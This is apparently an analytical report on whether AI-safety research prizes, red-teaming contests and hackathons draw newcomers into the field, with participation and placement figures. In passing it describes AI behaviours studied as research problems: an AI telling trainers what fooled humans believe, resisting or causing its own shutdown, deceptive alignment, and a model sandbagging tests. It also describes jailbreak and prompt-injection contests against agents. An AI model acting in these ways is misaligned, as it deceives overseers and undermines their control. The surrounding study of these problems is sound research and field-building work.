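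This disproves the claim as stated, but it doesn't show that the prize recruited him. He was applying for safety positions with the same work that won the prize. He had the central idea within an hour of starting to think about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 paper, and worked it out for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. By January 2019, CHAI (2019) was describing him as a former intern.

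One commenter concluded from Turner's account that beginners need small, steady rewards more than one large prize, so the money might do more as a flat subsidy for study and mentoring. Others pointed out that mentors were scarcer than money.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center's contest of early 2022 asked for much more specific work. It concerned eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. For example, a thief might steal a diamond guarded by an AI and feed the security camera a false picture. The AI may know that the diamond is gone. But if its trainers reward answers that look right to them, it can score just as well by saying whatever a fooled human would believe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that such training does not favor truthful answers.

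Entrants had to propose a training method, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to describe a situation in which the method would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, and said one with a promising new idea could earn $50,000. Many people suggested rewarding the AI for answers that vary with what is really happening, but an AI could satisfy this by picking at random among the stories that fit the video. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only an honourable mention.

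The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. According to its post *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people submitted an early batch of 30 proposals. The post lists eight winners, but one name appears twice, so seven people shared $70,000.

ELK paid an average of about $1,400 per proposal, less than the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, which drew only 10 entries. Money alone is therefore a poor explanation for why ELK drew more entries. ELK had a written problem and a stated standard for winning. It also had no fixed number of prizes, so a professional's polished entry did not reduce an amateur's chances. The field was also larger by 2022.

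It was possible to make progress in a few days. Holden Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education, spent an estimated 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. However, he had discussed AI safety at length with Christiano, ARC's head, which few outsiders had done.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s ELK contest mostly got people to engage with the problem. ARC said that several entries contained ideas new to its researchers, but that most explored approaches they had also considered. No prize exceeded $20,000. ARC had said in advance that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, so these results are less disappointing than they sound. There is also a little evidence that the awards motivated people. ARC gave a few for proposals that predated the contest, and one recipient,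 who had been on LessWrong for about a month, wrote under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder at ELK.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards went further in seeking newcomers. The organisers told people who had never done alignment research, "you're our main target audience", and listed finding promising researchers first among their aims. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the awards.

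The two problems were goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem. Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a game-playing agent that has always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level may have learned to run right, and will run past the coin if someone moves it. The shutdown problem is how to build a capable AI that doesn't resist being turned off or try to cause its own shutdown. An AI that accepts correction and shutdown is called corrigible.

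The AI Alignment Awards contest closed in May 2023 with 118 submissions. Seven won main prizes of between $5,000 and $16,000. These prizes totalled $61,000, far below the advertised maximum of $100,000 for a single entry. There were also honourable mentions of $1,000. The announcement gives their number as five but lists six recipients, one of them anonymous.

The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved two theorems suggesting that, under fairly weak conditions, more useful agents will more often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. He proposed avoiding this by training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which shutdown comes at different times. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility proof about agents that follow two reasonable-sounding rules: when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent picks the one that better serves its goal,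 and it never gives up any of its goal to change that chance. Snyder used a choice among four actions to show that these rules can lead to circular preferences.

Both entries draw on decision theory, and a specialist from a neighbouring field is the kind of outsider that the theory of prizes predicts. But the announcement doesn't give affiliations, so we can't tell from it whether newcomers won. At least one winning team had a connection to the contest. Ethan Perez, an adviser to the project, was on a four-person team that won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other models' behaviour, and the organisers divided the money among the other three.

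The judges rewarded understanding as well as solutions. John Wentworth wrote that Thane Ruthenis's $11,000 entry wasn't a particularly promising proposal, as Ruthenis recognised, but showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. That is a sensible way to judge entries in a search for talent. Entrants who won nothing may also have benefited. One commenter said the contest had forced them to read more about how complex alignment is.

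### The dispute over established researchers

People argued about the choice of judges as soon as the organisers announced the contest. A commenter named Jan skimmed the publication records of the four senior judges and counted one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference between them. He thought they could judge the entries well, but worried that an outside researcher would see a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars that couldn't persuade a single senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously.

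Sam Bowman agreed. He thought the large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small, insular community would together look "pretty fishy to established researchers". He expected the judging to be fair and thought good work might result, but he also thought the damage to the field's reputation would offset much of the benefit. Bowman was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, and he thought its more precise scoring rubric, larger panel and outside reviewers reduced the problem.

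A third critic, who had worked on corrigibility for years, objected to the format, in which entrants wrote about 500 words and students might judge the first round. The critic called this an essay contest and thought that calling it a research contest might offend actual researchers. The critic also associated two judges with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals.

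The organisers replied that established researchers weren't the main audience. They had chosen judges from the few people who had thought hard about these two problems, and several machine-learning researchers had seen the plans and not found them extremely weird. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel are better, other things being equal. But they argued that many core problems in alignment are not yet defined well enough for precise scoring.

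That last point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't answer Jan's complaint, since a problem can be vague even if its judge is well known. Jan was unconvinced, and guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react as he and Bowman had described. The organisers asked him for names.

The results can't show whether the judges or the essay format put off established researchers, because anyone put off wouldn't have entered. Established institutions do respond to other kinds of funding. The Alignment Project, a grant programme backed by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for its first round. UK AISI reports that 60 won funding, in fields including mathematics and economics. This suggests that the topic itself wasn't what kept academics away, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges or the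 essay format, because the programme also offers grants and has government backing.

### A contest for students

A smaller contest in 2022 recorded whether some of its entrants were new, which the larger ones didn't. The effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, invited students to write distillations, which are clearer and shorter explanations of existing alignment research. The group received 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting duplicates, and gave 17 prizes. Earlier, 165 people had filled in a form to say they were interested, and many of them probably went on to enter.

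Five of the entries came from Berkeley, most of them from students who had never had contact with the group. A couple of these students later joined its summer reading groups or came to its social events. An earlier, even smaller contest drew seven entries, and through it the organiser found two talented computer scientists who were new to AI safety.

These numbers are tiny, and joining a reading group is far short of starting a research career. But the organiser knew who was new to the group, so this is better evidence of entry than a list of winners from a contest with much larger prizes. The contest also took little labour, roughly 130 to 150 hours in total. Nearly half of the Berkeley entrants had heard about it from a flyer.

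### Where the winners went

The table below covers the winners of the AI Alignment Prize, the first batch of ELK winners and the main winners of the AI Alignment Awards. "Unknown" means that the information isn't in the contests' announcements or the comments under them.

| Winner | Contest | Position when they won | Two or more years later | Still on the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Alignment Prize, rounds 1–3 | MIRI associate | Announced ALTER's alignment research prize (2022) | Yes |
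| John Maxwell | Alignment Prize, round 1 | Unaffiliated | Won an award for an ELK proposal (2022) | Yes |
| Ryan Carey | Alignment Prize, round 4 | Unknown | Presenting a paper on shutdown (2023) | Yes |
| Scott Garrabrant | Alignment Prize, rounds 1, 2 and 4 | MIRI research fellow | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alexander Turner | Alignment Prize, rounds 3 and 4 | Student | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tobias Baumann, Caspar Oesterheld | Alignment Prize, round 1 | Foundational Research Institute | Unknown | Unknown |
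| Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter | Alignment Prize, round 2 | Australian National University (Everitt also at DeepMind) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Stuart Armstrong | Alignment Prize, round 2 | Future of Humanity Institute | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alex Mennen, Alex Zhu | Alignment Prize, rounds 1 and 2 | Unaffiliated | Unknown | Unknown |
| Abram Demski, Wei Dai | Alignment Prize, round 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
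| Sam Marks, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Maria Shakhova, Scott Viteri, Jacob Hilton, Holly Mandel and one anonymous winner | ELK, first batch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Thane Ruthenis, Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa, Paul de Font-Reaulx, Elliott Thornley, Maximilian Snyder, Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute, Karina Nguyen, Elliot Nelson | AI Alignment Awards | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

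Carey is the clearest example of a winner who kept working on the same narrow problem. He won in the fourth round for work on corrigibility. Four and a half years later, in a comment under Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), he described a new paper arguing that corrigibility is not quite the right guarantee to aim for.

We know that Kosoy, Maxwell and Carey stayed in the field because each of them reappeared in connection with a later safety contest. A winner who left for a job in finance would be listed as "unknown", so the table doesn't show what share of winners stayed. Many of the others are researchers with public careers, and an organiser could fill in most of the gaps with a few days' work.

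Even a complete table couldn't show what the prizes caused, because many winners were already in the field. At least seven of the 14 Alignment Prize winners had posts at research organisations when they won.

ELK allows a better comparison, between winners and people who narrowly missed out, because chance probably decided some of the cases near the line. ARC admitted to fuzzy judgement calls and slightly inconsistent standards between the two halves of the contest. The two groups are small, so only a large difference would be detectable, and the comparison would measure the effect of winning rather than the effect of holding the contest.

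### Other aims, and a prize without entrants

Not every research prize tries to recruit people. Open Philanthropy ran its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 to find arguments that might change its own views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. It received 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists six winning entries, which shared $225,000, according to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The winning entries included an argument that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years and an estimate that deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its trainers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default.

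If the contest had persuaded Open Philanthropy, it could have changed the field's direction through the funder's grants, even if no entrant changed topic. It seems not to have persuaded the funder. Schukraft told a reader that the entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He also asked researchers not to treat the winning pieces as a guide to the best topics, and few organisers say so plainly that they don't want their contest to steer research.

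Harms announced the newest research prize on corrigibility in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). He promised more than $100,000 in prizes for work done that year, with at least $60,000 of it due in mid-December, and a similar sum in grants. He still considered the number of people working directly on corrigibility "vanishingly tiny", three years after the AI Alignment Awards had offered prizes for it. Harms had a reason to stress the neglect, since he was trying to raise interest in the topic, and the number might have been even smaller without the earlier contest. But he would probably have noticed if that contest had created a lasting group of corrigibility researchers.

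As with the awards Harms made in September, there is no open call. He looks for good papers and posts himself and accepts suggestions. In 2019, a reader had proposed this approach as a remedy for falling participation in the AI Alignment Prize. Amateurs don't have to decide whether to compete with professionals. Harms also bars anyone currently at MIRI, his employer, from winning. Because there are no entries to count, the prize's effect is harder to study, but others can look for the result Harms hopes to see within a year, which is several people thinking of corrigibility as their subfield.

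## Red-teaming contests and bounties: who takes part

Research prizes have drawn dozens of entrants, or at most a couple of hundred, while red-teaming contests draw hundreds or thousands, largely because they take so little effort to enter. An ELK entrant had to understand a hard problem and invent a training method, whereas a contestant on Gray Swan's Arena just opens a web page, writes a message to a model and sees the response straight away. Such contests are well suited to reaching outsiders, but a large turnout is weak evidence that anyone has taken up safety work.

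Sponsors may care more about finding weaknesses in AI systems than about recruiting researchers. NIST, the US government's institute for measurement and standards, describes these contests as a way to find out how defences hold up against real adversaries. An AI company that helps pay for a contest gets data on how its models fail, whatever the participants do afterwards.

### People, attempts and submissions

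Almost 2,000 people took part in the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan and UK AISI held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 (Zou, Lin et al., 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*). A later contest on the same platform drew 464 participants (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The nonprofit Humane Intelligence enrolled 457 people in a pilot with NIST in autumn 2024 (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

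OpenAI offered the largest prize fund. Its 2025 challenge on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, offered $500,000 for previously unreported weaknesses, according to Weedon's *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (2025). Durner, one of the entrants, reports more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, whose members did well in the challenge, reports over 5,900 participants in *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

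| Contest | People | Attempts | Submissions | Prize fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST pilot, 2024 | 457 enrolled | – | – | – |
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | – | $171,800 |
| OpenAI's Kaggle challenge, 2025 | Over 5,900 | – | More than 600 | $500,000 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, reported in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 67,634 | $40,000 |

These numbers are hard to compare. Enrolment is the loosest measure of participation, since a person can enrol and never send a message. The Kaggle figure probably has the same problem. If all 5,900 people had contributed to the roughly 600 submissions, the average team would have had nearly ten members, so most people probably signed up and never submitted anything. Holistic AI, an AI governance software company, says in a press release that more than 600 research teams took part, which is consistent with this.

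Dziemian and colleagues count each try against a model as an attempt, and count a submission only when the participant asks for a ruling on the result. People made about four attempts for every submission, and about one submission in eight succeeded. A submission to OpenAI was a written report, sometimes with code and experiments, so OpenAI's 600 reports could easily have taken more hours of work than the 67,634 submissions to Gray Swan.

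### Most of the work comes from a few dozen people

In the contest with 464 participants, Dziemian and colleagues found that the top 50 accounted for about 88% of the activity, whether they measured it by attempts, submissions or successes. That works out to an average of roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes for each of the top 50, compared with about 80 attempts and two or three successes for each of the other 414.

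Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a small number of skilled participants, but persistence explains it at least as well. If the 50 most active participants made 88% of the attempts and had at most 88% of the successes, they succeeded no more often per attempt than everyone else. They may have chosen harder targets, which would hide some of their skill. The attacks that worked most widely are better evidence of individual talent. The analysis sorted them into five groups, four of which each came entirely from one person.

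Most of these people can't have done it for the money. At one minute per attempt, 4,800 attempts would take 80 hours. Even if the top 50 had shared the whole $40,000 equally, they would have earned about $10 an hour.

Prizes and successes in the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge were similarly concentrated. Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people, or about 8% of the participants, won prizes. The top ten won about $53,700 in total, nearly a third of the prize money, while the other 151 winners averaged about $780 each. Each of the top ten had between 835 and 924 distinct successes. Together they made up about 0.5% of the participants but produced at least 14% of all the successes in the contest.

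Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports totals up to December 2026, lists 4,508 red teamers, of whom 1,179 had at least one success. It is unclear whether these figures cover one challenge or several. If the proportion is typical, about three-quarters of participants never succeed.

This makes the entry effect easier to study. A contest with 464 participants has perhaps 50 plausible recruits, and an organiser could write to all of them in a day and ask what jobs they had before the contest and have now. Outsiders can't do this, because Gray Swan's leaderboard lists people by usernames such as "zardav" and "Bob1".

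### Recruiting for breadth

Humane Intelligence designed the NIST pilot to bring in as wide a public as possible. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol online. The organisers invited lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as software engineers, security professionals and AI researchers. Participants tested a meal planner, a travel adviser and a guide to films and television, tasks that didn't require specialist knowledge.

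Kennedy and colleagues give two reasons for recruiting this way. Most people who can test AI systems expertly and at scale already work for AI companies, which leaves governments and smaller developers short of testers. In-house teams may also be too alike to notice every kind of harm. Both reasons are about improving testing and would hold even if no participants went on to a career in safety.

Pilot participants could progress to a second exercise, which Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner held in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The organisers chose the red team from the pilot's 30 highest scorers, and four developers submitted AI products for the team to test. The organisers also asked the red teamers whether a NIST list of AI risks was a useful guide for such work, a question about method that is closer to research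 than finding another failure. A member of the public could therefore have gone from signing up online to advising on a government framework in under two months.

A third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covered nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region in late 2024. It tested for bias that depends on language and culture. Participants' backgrounds qualified them for this work, since an engineer who speaks only English would miss an insult in Thai or Tamil.

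Kennedy and colleagues say that the CAMLIS team came from "a broad spectrum of backgrounds, cultures, and disciplines", but they give no breakdown by occupation, education or previous experience for any of the three exercises. Open enrolment doesn't show who actually took part, so it is unclear how well the broad recruitment worked. Their description would fit a pilot with 400 security professionals and 57 other people, or the reverse.

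Dziemian and colleagues don't give a breakdown either, although they mention that experience varied. Zou and colleagues refer to "expert red-teamers", but their contest had a prize category for first-timers who succeeded. Gray Swan evidently wanted beginners in 2025 and got some. Its recruitment methods may have limited how different these beginners were from existing participants. A post advertising the contest, *Gray Swan AI's Biggest AI Jailbreaking Arena Yet!*, offered five Apple laptops as giveaways, with better chances for people who invited friends, and friends tend to resemble each other.

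The successful entrants in OpenAI's challenge who identified themselves were not new to AI. Shuo Chen, whose team finished in the top 20, does research in a machine-learning group in Munich. Holistic AI was among the ten winners. Durner, who received an honourable mention, writes in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that his entry built on earlier research. These are three successful entries out of more than 600, and people with a professional reputation have more reason to announce a result, so the full field may have been more varied.

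Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes an alliance in which Microsoft works with universities, researchers and regional experts. Microsoft can seek out the regions and specialities it lacks, whereas an open contest depends on who happens to hear about it. But an alliance of chosen experts is unlikely to discover talented people who aren't already known.

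### Who the early red teamers were

The best information about individual red teamers predates these contests. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They began with the people most active in online discussions about breaking language models and asked each interviewee to suggest others.

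Many of the interviewees were research scientists, software engineers or academics at places such as Google, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. Others included an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Half had a graduate degree, including eight with doctorates. Two listed high school as their highest education, and one had dropped out of community college.

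Of the 28 practitioners Inie and colleagues interviewed, the published table lists 24 as male, two as female and one as not male, and one gave no gender. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, but only four agreed to an interview, so the community may have been less male than the sample. They guess that women's lower average interest in tinkering with technology might explain the imbalance, and leave this for later research to test.

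Most interviewees did this in their own time, mainly out of curiosity and because they enjoyed it. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Many also worried about what AI might do if nobody tested it openly. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive was wrong to think he could keep more powerful systems under control, which is close to the concern behind much alignment research. Other motives were professional (one person said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this") or social, such as getting attention online.

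A contest does little to recruit people like these, because they were already breaking models without pay. It might do more for the person who wanted a job, by giving them a ranking to show employers. It could also direct a hobbyist's effort toward models and failures that developers want to fix.

Prizes could make such a community less open. Inie and colleagues found that members freely copied and adapted one another's work and were careful not to take credit for other people's ideas. The Agent Red-Teaming Challenge paid extra for being first to break a particular model on a particular task, which gave contestants the same reason for secrecy that OscarD saw in research prizes.

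Entrants in 2026 may not resemble this group. One interviewee thought the active scene on Twitter had at most a dozen people. Inie and colleagues sought out its most visible members, who may have differed from casual participants even then. A separate 92-user study they cite found that people without computing training could get models to break their rules, although those who thought they knew more about it tended to do better. This low barrier explains why the early community could include people from so many occupations.

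### A smaller pool by 2026

Taking part has since become harder. The Melbourne lawyer who led the original Arena's rankings was attacking chatbots, but contestants now mostly attack agents. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn in October 2026 that this takes significantly more technical expertise and that fewer people were both able and willing to do it. Membership of the community's chat channel had held steady, he said, but "it definitely would be shrinking" if Gray Swan didn't put a lot of effort into keeping people interested.

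Fredrikson has some commercial reason to call skilled red teamers scarce, because his company sells their services. But he also had a reason not to mention the decline, because the company advertises the size of its community. Gray Swan's advertised totals don't settle whether he is right. It advertises more than 15,000 red teamers in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* and more than 23,000 in *Test Safety at Scale*. Either number is far above the turnout for any one contest in the table. The 464 people in the later contest equal about 3% of the chat channel's 15,000 members.

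Participation fell from almost 2,000 to 464, and the prize fund fell by the same proportion, from $171,800 to $40,000. Both contests offered about $86 per participant, which is consistent with the Center for AI Safety's cost model. If that model is right, turnout fell because the prize was smaller. The number of capable people might not have changed, so the drop may not confirm what Fredrikson says.

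Two contests are too few to establish that the pool of participants has shrunk, especially since they differed in other ways. The earlier one ran for longer and offered laptops. It also allowed both direct attacks in conversation and attacks hidden in the material an agent works with, so it suited more kinds of people. Indirect Prompt Injection Black, which has $300,000 in prizes, should be a better test. At $86 in prize money per participant, it would attract about 3,500 people. A turnout of a few hundred would be good evidence that the pool has shrunk.

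### Bounties and private testing

AI labs' bounties are often more selective than contests. OpenAI took applications for its 2025 biology bounty, and Anthropic has used invitations. Even a bounty that accepts reports from anyone can favour experienced people by setting a high standard of proof. OpenAI's public bounty requires attacks that hijack an agent to succeed at least 50% of the time, whereas Dziemian and colleagues' contest generally tested each attack once per model, so a lucky success could count.

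This makes bounties less useful for finding newcomers, and the company's selection of participants limits what bounty records could show about entry into the field. A bounty open to anyone could show more if the company counted first-time reporters separately from regular ones.

Confidentiality also hides the later stages of a red teamer's career. Besides its public contests, Gray Swan runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards. According to Kahn, participants in the private arenas are vetted and sign nondisclosure agreements. There are good reasons to keep these tests private, but as red teamers become more trusted, outsiders can see less of their work. Those who want research jobs may therefore have little to show for their most advanced testing.

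### Where the beginner path leads

Gray Swan is responding to the rising barrier by training people. Besides the certificates and the route into client work, the redesigned Arena has beginner challenges that stay open between major contests. In its *Latest News*, Gray Swan presents the redesign as a way to make red teaming more accessible to people of all backgrounds. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could probably become fairly competent without years of experience.

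Since the first Arena contest, the rewards have included help getting security work. In *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*, Dziemian (2024) promised that contest's winners priority for jobs and internships at Gray Swan. The top ten in the 2025 challenge won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. Gray Swan's weekly practice series, *Proving Ground*, offers participants a way to build a record that "gets you hired for high-paying security engagements".

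Paid testing is therefore the most direct next step for contestants, and a security job is the next most likely. Both are useful to AI safety, since developers need people who can find weaknesses before criminals do. But a person can become very good at finding weaknesses without studying why a model has its goals or how to give it better ones. Of the rewards Gray Swan has offered, the interviews at UK AISI are the closest to alignment research. The institute tests models and also funds alignment work, so a job there might lead to more testing or to alignment research.

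A contest could help participants more by giving them something to publish, but Gray Swan's contests mostly don't. Dziemian and colleagues report that Gray Swan wrote their paper, which also lists authors from AI companies and government institutes. Participants supplied the paper's data by making 271,588 attempts. They could earn money and a ranking, but neither shows an employer that they can frame a question or explain a result.

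Contests that ask for written reports involve more scholarly work than those that reward a high score. At DEF CON, a large hacker convention, the second Generative Red Team challenge asked participants to find flaws missing from a model's documentation, so they had to understand what the developer had already disclosed. A winner of the grand prize for best single submission later described the experience in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, on the website of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

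OpenAI's challenge went furthest toward treating contestants as researchers. It ended with a workshop at which fifteen teams presented their work, some of them remotely from Europe and India. Durner reports that one team also examined the model's internal activity to find out why its attack worked. He planned a longer technical report of his own. Work like this could get somebody into alignment research, although the teams that produced it seem to have already had research skills.

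One of the two opening speakers was Samuel Marks, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic. A Sam Marks was among the first ELK winners in 2022. If they are the same person, he is an example of someone who won a research prize and was working in alignment a few years later.

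## Hackathons: what follow-up shows about careers

Hackathon participants should be easier to follow up than red-teaming contestants, who are often identified only by a username and a score. Hackathon teams write reports under their own names, and some organisers support the best teams for months afterwards. Apart Research, the nonprofit behind the Agent Attribution Hackathon, publishes more about its participants than other organisers do, and some of the local groups that host its events have published figures too.

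### From a weekend to a job

Apart's programme has three stages. The first is a weekend hackathon that almost anyone can join. Promising teams move on to the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning a rough report into a research proposal. The strongest then join a remote fellowship of four to six months, with mentoring and computing resources, and try to publish a paper. Apart expects most people to leave after the first weekend and prefers to focus its help on the few who seem best suited to research.

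By November 2025, Apart Research had counted more than 5,000 participants and 485 research reports from 45 hackathons. It had also counted 105 fellows, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. It had reported 1,248 participants around the start of 2024, and by early 2026 it was advertising more than 6,000.

Thirty placements are 0.6% of 5,000 participants and 29% of the number of fellows. Neither percentage is a success rate for hackathons.

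The 0.6% probably understates how many participants went on to safety jobs. Apart published these totals the same weekend as its largest hackathon so far, which had over 1,000 participants. If the 5,000 includes them, a fifth of the participants had not yet had time to find a job. Apart also hears about only some of the jobs. It says it had tracked little about participants at local sites, although organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had told it about several people who changed careers after its events. Better tracking would raise the percentage, but it would also count people who were heading for safety jobs before they took part.

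The 29% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the hackathon, because Apart chooses fellows for the quality of their research and then mentors them for months. Fellows would probably have done better than the average participant without the fellowship, and anything the fellowship added is not an effect of the hackathon. Apart also doesn't say that all 30 people were fellows, so 29% may not be the share of fellows who found jobs.

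It is also unclear what counts as a placement. In a reply to *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* (2025), Apart's director at the time listed jobs at METR, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but also at AIforAnimals and a startup he didn't name. At least four people went to one company, Martian, to lead research in a new interpretability team. He listed training programmes separately, so the 30 may exclude people who went on to further training.

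### The people behind the placements

The best-documented case began at the Code Red Hackathon of 22 to 24 March 2024. Apart ran it with METR, a research group that tests whether AI systems can carry out dangerous tasks on their own. METR needed many such tasks, for example watching a seller's website and sending an alert when computer chips come into stock. According to Apart Research's *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon* (2024), METR would pay $20 for a good idea and $200 for a good specification. For a working task, it would pay three times what a professional would be paid to complete it, plus a bonus, so the creator of a task that took a software engineer ten hours could earn up to $4,500.

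In mid-2025, Apart Research wrote that one participant, a serial entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, had joined METR's technical staff largely because of this event. This was apparently Sami Jawhar, whom Apart named later that year. He also worked on a project in Apart's lab and presented it at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

Apart's explanation is believable because the employer, METR, took part in the event and had a use for the work, so entrants were in effect doing a paid work trial. But METR can judge the effect better than Apart can, because METR knows whether it would have hired Jawhar through an ordinary application and who would otherwise have got the job.

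Two more of Apart's cases come from a single team. In June 2024, Apart and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, held a hackathon with 189 participants and 21 final entries. Apart Research's *Finding Deception in Language Models* describes a project on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide its abilities. The team added random noise to a model's parameters. Noise normally makes a model worse, but a sandbagging model did better for a while because the noise disrupted the sandbagging first.

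Cameron Tice, one of the five team members, later founded the safety organisation Geodesic Research. Another, Prithviraj Shahani, got a job at Anthropic, which Apart attributes to his portfolio. A third, Fedor Ryzhenkov, already worked at Palisade Research, another safety organisation. The project may have changed two careers, or it may have brought together two people who would have done well anyway. Either way, both successes came from one team, so they are not independent evidence about the other 484 reports.

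Tice's account of the hackathon's effect on him has become stronger over time. Just after the event, he called it his first chance to lead a safety research project and hoped it would be a launch pad for his "career shift". By November 2025, Apart was quoting him as saying that his life had changed the moment he applied. The earlier statement is better evidence of his original plans because he made it before he knew how things would turn out. It suggests that he already wanted to change career, in which case the hackathon may have affected how quickly he did so, or his chances of succeeding, more than his choice of goal.

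Others credit the fellowship. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics to founding Asymmetric Security and traces all her work in AI security to Apart. Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience, became a research lead at Martian. Luke Marks, later a research fellow at Anthropic, estimates that the fellowship advanced his career by 1.5 to 2 years. If he is right and would otherwise have reached the same position later, Apart added about two years to his time in safety work. Counting placements credits Apart as much for him as for someone who would never otherwise have entered the field.

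All this is testimony from Apart and from people grateful to it, and Apart describes its longer list as its best case studies.

### Costs, and why organisers collect stories

In mid-2025, Apart Research was about to run out of money. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months and asked for $954,800 to cover a year, 73% of it to pay eight full-time staff. By November it had about four. It told donors that it was reorganising and changing its priorities, partly in response to its own impact evaluations.

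In explaining the crisis, Apart's director said the organisation had been surprised by how important anecdotes were and had given them too little space in its grant applications. An organiser who acts on this will put scarce staff time into collecting good stories, which come from the people who stayed in touch. Finding out what happened to everyone else takes longer and will mostly turn up people who did nothing further in safety. Apart said in November 2025 that it was working to improve its tracking, but the three posts it asked donors to fund were in communications, research management and engineering.

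Apart estimated that a hackathon with more than 300 participants would cost $12,500, or about $42 per participant, compared with $1,000 for a Studio place and $5,000 for a fellow. But the director said that most staff hours went to the lab and the research accelerator, so dividing the cost of a hackathon by the number of placements would leave out most of the cost of producing them.

### Who comes to a hackathon

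Apart's AI Manipulation Hackathon of January 2026 was about detecting and resisting attempts by AI systems to manipulate people. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the manipulation hackathon drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects across 26 countries, and that the top teams could present posters at a workshop in Paris the following month. The prizes came to $2,000, or about $4 per participant, so few people can have come for the money.

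Probably not all 500 did research. The invitation to the event, Apart Research's *AI Manipulation Hackathon*, already advertised "500+ builders", which suggests that the later figure counts sign-ups. Local organisers who counted attendees found far fewer people per report.

| Event | People counted | Reports | People per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception detection, June 2024 | 189 participants | 21 | 9 |
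| AI manipulation, January 2026 | 500+ participants | 70 | 7 |
| Two Mexican hubs, June 2026 | 65 attended | 19 | 3.4 |
| Bogotá hub, June 2026 | 33 attended | 11 | 3 |

If three people worked on each of Apart's 485 reports, about 1,450 people finished one, or fewer if some came to several events. Thirty placements would be a rate of about 2%, which is a fairer estimate than 0.6%. We still can't tell how much of that rate is due to the event and how much to the ambitions of the people who finished.

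The last two rows come from the Global South AI Safety Hackathon, which Apart ran with 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. They provide the best recent information about which participants were new to AI safety. AI Safety México's *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (2026) reports that 106 people registered and 65 attended, mostly students or people early in their careers. None had done or published AI safety research before. Many expected to build a product, and mentors had to steer them toward a research question. Apart later accepted one of the 19 projects into its fellowship.

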